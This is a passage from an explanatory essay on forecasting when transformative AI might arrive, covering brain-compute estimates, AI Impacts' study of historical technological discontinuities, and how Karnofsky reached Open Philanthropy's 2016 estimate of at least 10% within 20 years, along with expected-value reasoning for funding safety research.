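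Muehlhauser was more sceptical and gave hardware extrapolations very little weight. Most AI scientists he had spoken to thought software would be the bottleneck. He noted that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that finds its own energy in the wild and works with others to build a home. Forecasters sometimes added years for the difficulty of software, but all the adjustments he had seen were guesses.

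He found it a bit interesting that hardware trends and expert surveys pointed to similar dates. But many experts may have taken their dates from Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolations, which had been famous for years, so counting both the trends and the surveys as evidence could mean counting the same calculation twice.

Open Philanthropy later asked Carlsmith, a member of its staff, to look more closely at the brain's computing power. For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The method Carlsmith trusted most starts with 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals reaching synapses each second and allows 1 to 100 calculations for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPS was enough to match the brain's abilities, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ was needed.

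Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, assuming that it detects edges and motion. Carlsmith objected that the retina does a lot more, such as anticipating movement and adapting to different light. Estimates based on recent neural networks that predict the retina's signals range from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOPS for a whole brain, far above Moravec's. Carlsmith treated these estimates as weak evidence for a higher figure, because the networks may use much more computing power than the task requires.

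All these figures are estimates of how much computing power would be *enough*. Carlsmith compared the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. A builder could learn from the count how many bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

In 2020 a graphics processor costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOPS, so ten of them would match Carlsmith's best guess for about $100,000. But nobody could make them think like a person, which Carlsmith stressed was a substantial further challenge. In machine learning, developers create software by *training* a system, which means running it repeatedly while adjusting it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained by playing about 5 million games of Go against itself.

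Suppose a system needs 10¹⁵ FLOPS to run, which cost $100 an hour at Grace's 2015 price. If it needs 30 years of running time to learn as much as an adult knows, training costs about $26 million. If it learns a thousand times more slowly than a person, training costs $26 billion. The hardware to run the system would then be affordable long before anyone could afford to train it. In 2020, Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra built a timeline model around the cost of training.

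### How AI Impacts measured jumps

Extending a trend also assumes that it will continue. If one advance put AI decades ahead of its earlier trend, AI could arrive much sooner than forecasters expected and give whoever built it a sudden advantage. From 2015 to 2020, AI Impacts therefore studied how often technologies had made such jumps. At the start of the project, AI Impacts offered between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples, according to Discover.

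AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the invention caused a discontinuity of 95 years.

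AI Impacts called a discontinuity moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it was worth more. It also judged whether each discontinuity was *robust*, meaning a clear break from an established trend. A point far above the trend line is less surprising if the earlier data are sparse or erratic.

To find cases, the AI Impacts (2019) team gathered about ninety suggestions from Facebook, the question site Quora, personal contacts and the bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They then looked for measures with enough historical data. Because they deliberately looked for jumps, their results can give at most a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

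### What the trends showed

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported the results for 37 trends, or 38 by the project's final count. Just over half, 20 of the 38, had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. Twelve had one that was both large and robust. Ten events were responsible for all of these:

| Event | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
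| *Great Eastern* steamship | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
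| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Several famous inventions are missing. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in deaths from syphilis, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin produced at most a moderate jump, based on doubtful data. Neither of the two AI trends had a discontinuity of ten years or more. Chess programs improved very smoothly, and AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, was only a few years ahead of a two-year-old trend.

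Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that liners reached around 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing was at least 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes kept improving in speed and range without affecting the Atlantic record. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, in about 16 hours, they flew about four times as fast as the best liner.

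Someone could have foreseen the jump in the Atlantic record by watching aeroplanes, but not from the record alone. Grace made the same point about missiles, which must fly extremely fast to cross an ocean. Anyone following the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted the jump that would come once rockets had enough range.

### Jumps and warning time

If AI improves without large jumps, systems somewhat below human level will give some warning of human-level ones. A large jump, like one of Bostrom's fast takeoffs, could leave little time to prepare. In her interview with Filan, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Grace described the frequency of jumps as "not never, but it's not that common".

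The trends averaged about one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years. At that rate, the chance of one in a given trend over the next twenty years is about 2%. But some of the trends include long periods in which very little happened. Discontinuities seem much more important when measured by progress instead of time, since on average they accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend. For a technology that has to improve a great deal and is improving quickly, 14% is probably the better guide. Grace said the results made her think discontinuities were more common than she had believed.

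The results depend on which examples people suggested and on how the researchers extended each trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. Ship sizes were growing faster than either trend, though, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that fits this faster growth. Grace expected further checking to add or remove no more than three events from the list of ten.

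*A prior for technological discontinuities* gives an idea of how much the search for jumps inflated AI Impacts' results. It covers 50 technologies, of which 12 seemed to have had a big discontinuity. Its author guessed that a third of those would prove large and robust on closer inspection. That would be 8% of the technologies, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends. The author suspected that even 8% was too high.

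A low rate of jumps doesn't guarantee a long warning, because a trend can speed up without jumping. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year to rising by 164, yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity in the record as a whole. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at some point, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a discontinuity. If that pattern is real, a jump in AI would be a warning of faster progress, though Grace cautioned that she had checked the pattern only quickly.

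### Whether AGI would be an exception

Many people in the community expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, regardless of how other technologies had developed. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* collects and responds to their arguments. AI Impacts' staff found none of the arguments convincing, but considered the question open.

Humans are vastly more successful than other apes, although little evolutionary time separates them. One argument infers from this that a small improvement in intelligence near the human level may produce an enormous gain in ability, and that AI developers may run into the same effect. AI Impacts replied that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not for the things humans now excel at, such as science. By that standard, early humans may not have been far ahead of their relatives. Someone who had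 been selecting for scientific ability all along could probably have produced an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was somewhat worse at science than humans are. Humans may also owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets them share discoveries.

This reply works only if AI developers aim directly at the abilities that matter. If they train systems for something else and general intelligence appears as a by-product, their position is more like evolution's. The project's data make this a serious possibility. Sixteen of its trends measured product features that were not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22.

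Some people expected a jump because intelligence might depend on one simple idea that somebody will find all at once. AI Impacts answered that people have discovered many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. It would change its mind if there were strong reason to think intelligence was unusually simple and simple inventions often caused jumps.

Others pointed out that training an AGI would take much more computing power than running it, so a laboratory with enough computers to train one could run a huge number of copies as soon as it finished. AI Impacts replied that most software can be copied widely as soon as it is finished. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines in a day, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying would make a jump bigger if the first AGI were already far better than earlier systems, but it would not cause the jump.

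Machines might also have a sudden impact when they pass human level, because a machine slightly worse than the people it competes with may be worth little, and one slightly better a great deal. AI Impacts thought a sudden change unlikely, because people's abilities vary widely and machines overtake them at different tasks at different times. Its figures for individual skills mostly support this. Programs took about 38 years to go from beginner to top human level at draughts and about 21 years at the video game *StarCraft*. But such long gaps can't be relied on, since programs went from beginner to superhuman level at image recognition on ImageNet in about three years.

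## How Open Philanthropy reached "at least 10% within 20 years"

In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky published a probability for advanced AI that rested mainly on conversations with researchers, not on surveys or hardware trends. Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and led its offshoot, Open Philanthropy, which was about to make AI risk a priority. Karnofsky wrote that transformative AI had a "nontrivial likelihood" of arriving within 20 years, and explained what he meant with two figures:

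- He put the probability at 10% or more. He was fairly, but not highly, confident that the most thorough investigation possible would agree, and described this figure as moderately robust.
- He was highly confident that such an investigation would put the probability at 1% or more.

Muehlhauser later gave the deadline as 2036.

Both figures are lower limits, and Karnofsky gave no median date. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that transformative AI was also "quite plausibly more than 100 years away". The two statements are compatible. If the chance of arrival is the same every year and comes to exactly 10% over 20 years, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after 20 × ln 2 ÷ ln(1/0.9), or about 132 years.

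Karnofsky thought the only defensible position on timing was very high uncertainty, and that forecasting it might be futile. He gave a figure anyway because Open Philanthropy had to decide how much senior staff time to spend on AI that year.

### What would count as transformative AI

Karnofsky's rough definition, based on the agricultural and industrial revolutions, left a lot to judgment, so he added a detailed one to help people decide later whether transformative AI had arrived. AI can meet it by doing all the work of the scientists behind such a transition, by doing most of the work people are paid for, or by causing the transition directly. AI scientists would only have to be capable of working alone, though in practice people might work alongside them and make faster progress. Paid work is judged by the jobs that existed in 2016, since new occupations might otherwise appear as fast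 as machines took over the old ones. Karnofsky thought AI that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one too, but neither strictly implies the other.

Karnofsky's broad definition of transformative AI raised his probability. AI could qualify by doing a few important things very well, without most human abilities, so it could be developed in many different ways. The definition also affected how he read the surveys about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Almost any HLMI would count as transformative, but transformative AI might not be an HLMI, so it should arrive no later than HLMI and perhaps much earlier. The exception was a machine that could do people's jobs but cost far more than employing them. Karnofsky considered this a minor problem because computing usually gets cheaper quickly.

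### Surveys and hardware trends

Karnofsky discussed surveys and trends first because he expected readers to find them the most useful evidence, but he gave them little weight. For both, he relied on Muehlhauser, who had reviewed AI timelines for Open Philanthropy in October 2015 and concluded that "very little" was known about them.

Karnofsky considered Müller and Bostrom's poll of the most-cited AI researchers the most useful survey. The respondents' median date for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2024 and their mean was 2034, both within his 20 years. But he suspected that they had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts they could investigate.

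He also saw reasons their dates could be wrong in either direction. The dates might be too early because people who answer such surveys may be unusually enthusiastic about AI. Respondents who extrapolated from past progress may also have overlooked how fast the field was growing, which would make their dates too late. For example, Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million, and OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion. Researchers might also misjudge other people's specialities, either by assuming that a slow field will move as fast as their own or by missing an approach that could solve a problem they find hard.

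Muehlhauser also worried that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may tend to say 10 to 50 years. Ten years feels like the soonest reasonable answer when nobody can see a clear path, and more than 50 feels overconfident. He had noticed that when he changed someone's mind about one part of their reasoning, such as the importance of past failures, their overall estimate rarely changed. This suggested that people's estimates did not come from the reasons they gave, and he acknowledged that the same might be true of his own.

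Karnofsky took from the hardware estimates only that computers might already match the brain's processing power, or had a reasonable chance of doing so within 20 years. He usually liked extrapolating trends, but nobody had a trend that measured progress towards transformative AI. One review of thousands of old technology forecasts had found that those based on quantitative trends succeeded most often, though a footnote to the post on Open Philanthropy's website adds that the advantage was not statistically significant once the reviewers allowed for the type of technology and the length of the forecast.

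### A few general methods or very many special ones

Karnofsky gave more weight to how many separate advances transformative AI would need. He distinguished *intellectual functions*, such as studying physics or writing a memo, from the *underlying algorithms*, the step-by-step operations on data that carry them out. If each part of a scientist's work, such as reading papers, choosing a question or designing an experiment, needs its own algorithm, researchers have to make a long series of specialised discoveries. If the brain instead reuses a small set of algorithms with minor changes, a few discoveries could bring rapid progress on almost every function.

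Many of the people Karnofsky spoke to assumed that progress would come from a large number of specialised insights. He thought AI research and neuroscience were also compatible with progress coming from general methods. Most past progress in AI had come from specialised methods, but deep learning was some evidence for general ones. The same technique had improved image recognition, speech recognition and Go, and in 2015 it had produced a system that played many Atari games at a human-like level without being tuned for each.

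The Atari result was evidence that one method could learn many tasks, but the researchers trained a separate copy of the system on each game. The post's footnotes say that a single copy able to play them all would have been "extremely impressive". Researchers were also applying deep learning to translating phrases and describing pictures, but it had rarely matched people at those tasks.

From all this, Karnofsky concluded there was a "live possibility" that deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough for transformative AI. He thought people who knew the methods well were the best judges of how likely this was.

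### The inventory of core open problems

He got that judgment mainly from three technical advisers. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Chris Olah were researchers at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Jacob Steinhardt was a PhD student at Stanford. For several months they had been writing a document on "core open problems", types of reasoning that seemed important and that people could do but researchers had not managed to reproduce in machines. They also discussed lines of research that might solve each problem. Open Philanthropy then invited three more early-career researchers to a meeting at its offices, and all six kept working on the document together.

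Karnofsky did not publish the list, and left it to the researchers to decide whether they would. He reported what he had learned from the discussions:

- It was easy to imagine, though far from certain, that progress on a fairly small number of core problems would bring AI to human level or beyond in a large number of fields.
- The list was not clearly very long, although the group could easily have missed many problems.
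- Several problems might share a solution, and extending deep learning might solve many of them.
- None clearly required a large number of major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or further study of the brain itself.
- Taken together, the participants' own estimates pointed to a 10% or greater chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

Karnofsky said that one problem, unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, could turn out to be very hard and slow progress dramatically, but he saw no reason to be confident that it would. He contrasted AI with growing meat from stem cells, where he could point to several difficult steps, some of them certain to involve slow experiments and approval by regulators.

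He trusted the advisers' sense of what was difficult more than his own. For instance, creativity seemed mysterious and very human to him, but he learned from them that a system with a good model of a problem and a way of evaluating solutions can produce ideas people would call creative without much difficulty.

He did not explain how he combined the participants' estimates, or how they got from a list of problems to a probability. Shared solutions and missing problems matter at least as much to that probability as the length of the list. To take an invented example, suppose five problems remain, each with an independent 60% chance of being solved within 20 years. The chance of solving all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If a single method would solve three of them together, only three separate successes are needed, and the chance rises to 0.6³, or about 22%. But if the group has missed five equally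 difficult problems, the chance of solving all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

### Earlier false alarms

A common objection was that AI researchers had made overconfident predictions before, so new ones deserved little trust. To investigate this for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser read histories of AI and tracked down the original sources of many well-known predictions.

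He concluded that hopes for human-level AI had peaked only once, from 1956 to 1973. Some predictions from that period really were optimistic, such as Good's 1962 guess that machines would set off an explosive development in science by 1978, but later writers had exaggerated others. In the same passage as his famous twenty-year prediction, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involved rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, or meeting others face to face. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this, and his denial is believable because the article contained other mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

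In the boom of the early 1980s, companies bought *expert systems*, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. One that configured computer orders was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Researchers who remembered the earlier disappointment warned against promising too much, and the term "AI winter" comes from a panel they held in 1984. The collection of predictions that MIRI had commissioned included only three forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, all based on extrapolating computing power.

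Karnofsky therefore counted only one clear false alarm. He agreed that researchers tend to be overenthusiastic about their own field and that this was a reason to discount their forecasts somewhat. But he did not think the history justified discounting them much further.

There was only one major false alarm, which counters the claim that AI researchers always predict success and always fail, but one case is a small sample. Few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after 1973, so the lack of later failures doesn't show that they had become better at predicting it. Leading researchers had expected it within a couple of decades in only one earlier period whose predictions had all come due, and those predictions were wrong.

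Muehlhauser also asked whether he would have believed the optimists at the time. He thought he might well have if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have sided with the sceptics. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any that existed. At the same event, Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, and John Pierce of Bell Labs asked, "how long do we have to wait?" Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique in 1965, which Muehlhauser had expected to be weak but found largely correct.

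Muehlhauser admitted he could never know how Dreyfus's report would have seemed to someone who did not know what happened next. Karnofsky was less optimistic and saw a substantial chance that Open Philanthropy would have believed the early forecasts. He had spent more than 40 hours on the question in 2016, but he too had relied most on researchers who were excited about the newest methods.

Muehlhauser later looked beyond AI to better judge how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he found it hard to learn much from past attempts, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to check.

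### Friends, early careers and private conversations

Karnofsky himself listed most of the weaknesses in his evidence. He described his three main advisers as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and as junior researchers who did not represent the field. He worried about being in an "echo chamber". But he argued that all three were at the forefront of AI research, and that he had followed their detailed discussions instead of collecting quick guesses. He thought it would be unwise to ignore what he had learned just because it came from friends.

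Open Philanthropy also requested 35 conversations with AI researchers whom its staff did not already know well, and made a particular effort to find sceptics. Twenty-five took place, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected and saw few signs that their own conclusions were clearly unreasonable.

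This check was useful but easy to pass. The conversations were often short, and most of the researchers had not thought much about AI risk. Someone who finds a 10% estimate "not clearly unreasonable" might have said the same of 3%. A few prominent researchers whom Open Philanthropy suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, as Dreyfus had refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire.

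The advisers' short careers may also have affected their estimates. In the survey Grace and colleagues ran that summer, newcomers' answers implied a much shorter wait for human-level AI than the answers of people with long experience in their subfield, though this doesn't show which group was right.

Karnofsky would have preferred leading researchers from many parts of AI to discuss the problems at length and then perhaps make forecasts using the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing the group's. But he doubted they would take part, because the work was slow, speculative and unlikely to help their careers. Even if they agreed, it might take years.

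Because the conversations were private, Karnofsky did not expect his post to convince outsiders. They could check the surveys and hardware trends, but he did not think these alone justified his view. To check the rest, they would have to become experts or find advisers they trusted as much as he trusted his. Anyone else who accepted the 10% figure was relying on his judgment of the people he had talked to.

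#### Obstacles that nobody had noticed

The lack of clear obstacles was central to Karnofsky's case, but a group can miss an obstacle because it doesn't understand the problem well enough. This had happened in early AI research. The first researchers did not know how people think, but most of them expected to find out within a few years, according to one history that Muehlhauser quotes. Some also believed that a program that played great chess would reveal the core of human intelligence. If asked in 1960 to list the core problems, they might also have given a short list.

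Karnofsky accepted that the group could have missed many problems. He replied that when people name a human ability they are sure will be hard to automate, AI researchers have usually already thought about it in more depth. He considered the group's views the best available substitute for those of perfectly informed people. That is a good reason to prefer their list to an outsider's, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. He partly allowed for this, since he was only moderately confident in the 10% figure and accepted that a thorough investigation might produce an estimate as low as 1%.

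### Karnofsky's earlier scepticism

Karnofsky had earlier doubted that work on AI risk was a good use of money. In 2007 he met supporters of MIRI, then known as the Singularity Institute, and found their ideas interesting. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. In a conversation published by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he compared the institute's research to trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. Amodei, one of the 2016 advisers, was on the same call and was also sceptical. He suspected that the institute's concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would not apply to what happened.

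In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky argued that advanced AI would probably be a tool that gives advice, as Google Maps does, rather than an agent that acts on its own. He also said it was unclear whether AGI was "imminent enough to be relevant", but he would have found the institute's case for funding strong enough if this and a few similar doubts had been his only objections.

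Karnofsky later explained this change of opinion in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). He had assumed that if the institute's arguments were good, experts would support them, and that their silence meant they knew of strong counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people in machine learning and found that their colleagues mostly had no such arguments and weren't interested. He expected AI researchers to ignore or dismiss Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but Russell agreed with a central part of it, and Karnofsky found the criticisms he saw unpersuasive. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference confirmed his new view, and he concluded that no academic field had real expertise on the dangers of advanced AI.

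So by early 2015 he believed that the risk was real, but he changed his mind about timing only during that year. In August, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) still called the arrival date of HLMI "highly uncertain" and gave no probability, although it cited Müller and Bostrom's survey. Nine months later, Open Philanthropy was ready to give a figure. The discussions with the technical advisers are a more likely reason for this than the survey, which GiveWell had already cited in August.

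The new estimate also weakened one of his old objections. He had thought early technical safety work would probably be useless, because AI would rely on very different methods by the time it was dangerous. This argument is less convincing if transformative AI may be only 20 years away.

### Why he did not consider it Pascal's mugging

In 2012 Karnofsky had also rejected the common argument that the institute's goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified donating. He called this a form of *Pascal's mugging*, which means acting on a tiny, unsupported probability because the benefit would be huge. The institute's leading figures rejected such arguments too.

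In 2016 he had to explain why his own argument was different. He agreed that being unable to prove a probability very low does not make it reasonably high. But he said that his 10% came from an investigation that could have ended in a lower figure, and he described the results that would have changed his mind:

| What he found | What would have lowered his estimate |
|---|---|
| A list of core problems that was not clearly long, with possible shared solutions | A longer and more varied list |
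| Advisers whose estimates pointed to 10% or more | Advisers who gave lower estimates |
| A 10% date of 2024 (median) or 2034 (mean) in the best survey | A much later 10% date |
| Hardware that might already match the brain | Hardware that was clearly several decades short |

The results about core problems and the advisers' estimates mattered most. Either could have led him to a much lower probability. But he didn't say in advance how many core problems would have been too many, and it is hard to know how differently he would have read a list twice as long.

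He also argued that 10% was within the range where he could tell one probability from another, and compared transformative AI with developments that might seem about as likely to someone who hadn't investigated them. He gave a 5% chance or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years, and the same chance that a drug comparable to the leukaemia drug Gleevec would be extremely effective against a broad range of cancers by then. In a footnote, he excluded cases where AI was the main reason for the breakthrough, since transformative AI could otherwise have caused both developments.

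These comparisons show that Karnofsky did not give 10% to every ambitious technology, but all three figures came from his own judgment, so they don't show that AI deserved 10% rather than 5%. He gave AI a higher figure mostly because he could name the obstacles to stem-cell meat but not those to transformative AI, so the comparison has the same weakness as the inventory.

Some critics thought such an extreme prediction needed much stronger evidence. Karnofsky partly agreed, but answered that the world had been through two comparable transitions in the last 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300. Two transitions in 10,000 years implies a chance of about 0.4% in any 20 years, which is below even his 1% figure, while one in 300 years implies about 7%. Karnofsky thought the later period was arguably the better guide, because each revolution had sped up innovation and so made another more likely.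 But the 7% covers transitions of every kind, not just those caused by AI.

He also wrote that none of his evidence seemed to support a probability below 10%, and that he could find no solid justification for one. A critic could reply that he had no solid justification for 10% either, only the opinions of a few researchers. Karnofsky admitted that all his evidence had major flaws, but doubted that he could improve on it soon. He thought his estimate was very unlikely to fall below 10% without at least another six to twelve months of work or important new information. He went ahead without either because a 10% chance was enough for what he had to decide.

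## Why a probability threshold replaced the median date

Karnofsky gave the chance of transformative AI within 20 years instead of a median date because he needed that chance to decide how his staff should spend their time. People preparing for a disaster rarely need to know the median date, by which it has a 50% chance of having happened. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. If the chance stays the same every year, the median date of the eruption is about three years away. A mayor who did nothing for the first two years because of that date would be taking a 36% risk that the volcano erupts in that time.

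### The rule

A funder considering safety research can compare its cost with the harm it is likely to prevent. Five quantities matter:

- *p*: the chance that the AI arrives within the funder's planning period
- *q*: the chance of a bad outcome if it arrives
- *r*: the share of that risk that the research removes
- *L*: the loss if the bad outcome happens
- *C*: the cost of the research

The research is worth funding if

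*p* × *q* × *r* × *L* > *C*

which is the same as

*p* > *C* ÷ (*q* × *r* × *L*)

The right-hand side is the probability threshold. The median date does not appear in it.

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. A research programme costs $10 million. The chance of a bad outcome, given arrival, is 5%, and the programme removes one ten-thousandth of that risk. The loss is $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. The threshold is then

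10⁷ ÷ (0.05 × 0.0001 × 10¹⁴) = 0.02, or 2%

If the chance of arrival is 10%, the programme prevents an expected $50 million of harm, five times its cost. If the chance is 1%, it prevents $5 million and isn't worth funding. The threshold also depends heavily on how much of the risk the programme removes. If it removes only a hundred-thousandth, the threshold rises to 20%, and a 10% chance of arrival would no longer justify funding it.

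A funder with a limited budget also has to consider what else the money could do. If its other grants produce $10 of benefit for every dollar, the AI programme has to do at least as well, which raises the threshold from 2% to 20%. A low chance of arrival can therefore justify some funding for a cause, but giving it priority over other causes requires a higher chance.

### How much depended on the 10%

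Karnofsky's 10% was an estimate of *p*. He did not write down a formula like this or name a threshold. He did explain that if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years had been negligible, he would still have made AI risk one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but would not have given it such high priority in 2016. His threshold for high priority was therefore somewhere between "negligible" and 10%.

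Karnofsky also explained why a 10% chance was enough. Open Philanthropy had considered US policy reforms that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He thought the stakes with transformative AI were so much higher that they more than made up for a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years" discount. That discount divides the expected benefit by ten, so his claim holds if the stakes are more than ten times as high and everything else is equal.

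Other things were not clearly equal, and he gave no figures for *q* or *r*. His rough impression was that a global catastrophe caused by an AI accident was not very likely, because he expected people to take precautions. His biggest reservation had long been that work on such a distant technology "could easily be futile". But few people were working on the problem, so a new funder might achieve more. Scott Alexander made the same point on Slate Star Codex in 2015, writing that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one fight as the world had ever spent on AI risk.

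Karnofsky's commitment was also limited. He was committing senior staff time more than money, because few grants were ready to make, and he planned to review the decision after about a year. A funder can reasonably accept weaker evidence for a year of staff time than for a permanent programme.

He chose 20 years because he thought philanthropists should treat anything that might happen within that time as urgent. Philanthropy often takes a very long time to produce results, especially when it helps a research field grow. This is a good reason to start early, but it also means that some of the 10% probability may be for AI that arrives too soon for the funding to help. For example, a new field that needs 15 years to produce useful results can't help with AI that arrives in year eight.

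### Ten percent in 20 years does not mean soon

A chance of at least 10% within 20 years is compatible with a median date more than a century away, though it is easy to mistake for a prediction that AI is near. If the chance is the same every year, 10% over 20 years is about 0.53% a year, since 0.9947²⁰ is about 0.9. At that rate, as in the earlier calculation, the median wait is about 132 years, which puts the median date in 2148. For Karnofsky's more cautious figure of 1% within 20 years, the median wait is almost 1,400 years, not far from Aaronson's "few thousand years".

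The yearly chance is unlikely to be constant, so neither median is a forecast. But the calculation shows that someone can accept his 10% and still expect never to see transformative AI.

A forecast with an earlier median may give less reason to act within a given period. Suppose one person is sure that AI will arrive between 25 and 35 years from now, with a median of 30 years, while another gives it a 0.53% chance every year, which puts the median about 130 years away. A funder who plans 20 years ahead has more reason to act on the second forecast, because it gives a 10% chance that AI will arrive in that time and the first gives none.

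A funder can also think AI will probably arrive late and still spend most of its money on the possibility that it arrives early. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) is an online argument about whether Open Philanthropy had expected AI to arrive later than it should have. One participant said that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding had been aimed at scenarios with timelines shorter than 30 years and a higher risk of disaster. Another thought that funders who mostly expect AI to be far off, and pay for research "just in case", tend to get papers that do more harm than good. A third called this a poor description of how the staff had thought. If the second participant is right about such funders, expecting AI to arrive late lowers *r* because it leads them to choose worse projects.

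### The comparison with home insurance

The Future of Life Institute made a threshold argument without giving a number. It argued that people can support a modest investment in AI safety research without believing that the risks are high, as long as they believe the risks are "non-negligible", just as a small chance of fire is enough to justify insuring a house.

Some decisions don't depend on a median date, such as whether to insure a house. Suppose the house is worth $300,000 and insurance costs $600 a year. The premium equals the expected loss if the chance of a fire destroying the house is 0.2% a year. At that rate, the median wait for such a fire is about 346 years, but people don't put off buying insurance for that reason. Many would pay even if the chance were somewhat lower, because losing a home would hurt them far more than paying the premiums.

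The comparison with insurance is weaker in other ways. Insurers can estimate the chance of fire from the records of many houses, but there are no records of earlier arrivals of human-level AI. Insurance also pays out after the fire, whereas safety research has to help prevent the disaster. Safety research is more like an untested sprinkler system, so the buyer has to ask how likely it is to work. The argument also supports only a *modest* investment, and doesn't show how much to spend or whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

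FLI also made a more extreme version of the argument, saying that starting safety research now is smart as long as we are "not 100% sure" that superhuman AI won't arrive this century. Almost nobody is completely sure of that, so almost any belief about timelines would pass this test. FLI's other reason is stronger. Like Muehlhauser in 2014, it argued that some of the safety problems may take decades to solve.

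### Whether the threshold can fall too low

The threshold is *C* / (*q* × *r* × *L*), so it approaches zero as the loss, *L*, grows. If the loss includes everyone who might ever live, the threshold can become so small that no evidence about timelines could bring *p* below it.

The journalist Dylan Matthews made this objection in *Vox* after attending an effective altruism conference in 2015. He imagined a wizard who offers to save humanity from extinction for $10, in a passage quoted in *my expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021). If 10⁵² people might live in the future, paying the wizard looks worthwhile even if there is almost no chance that he is telling the truth. Matthews concluded that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything". According to *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015), people at the conference had told him that reducing AI risk was enormously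 important even if the chance of success was arbitrarily small, although MIRI had rejected that argument years earlier.

Matthews had suggested that a donation might have around a 10⁻⁶⁶ chance of preventing extinction. In Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Alexander answered that such tiny probabilities are unreasonable, because nobody has enough evidence about AI to be that sure a donation would fail. He described a series of absurd coincidences, including a tornado, a meteorite, a terrorist bomb and someone winning the Powerball lottery twice in a row. Their combined probability was about 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times Matthews's figure.

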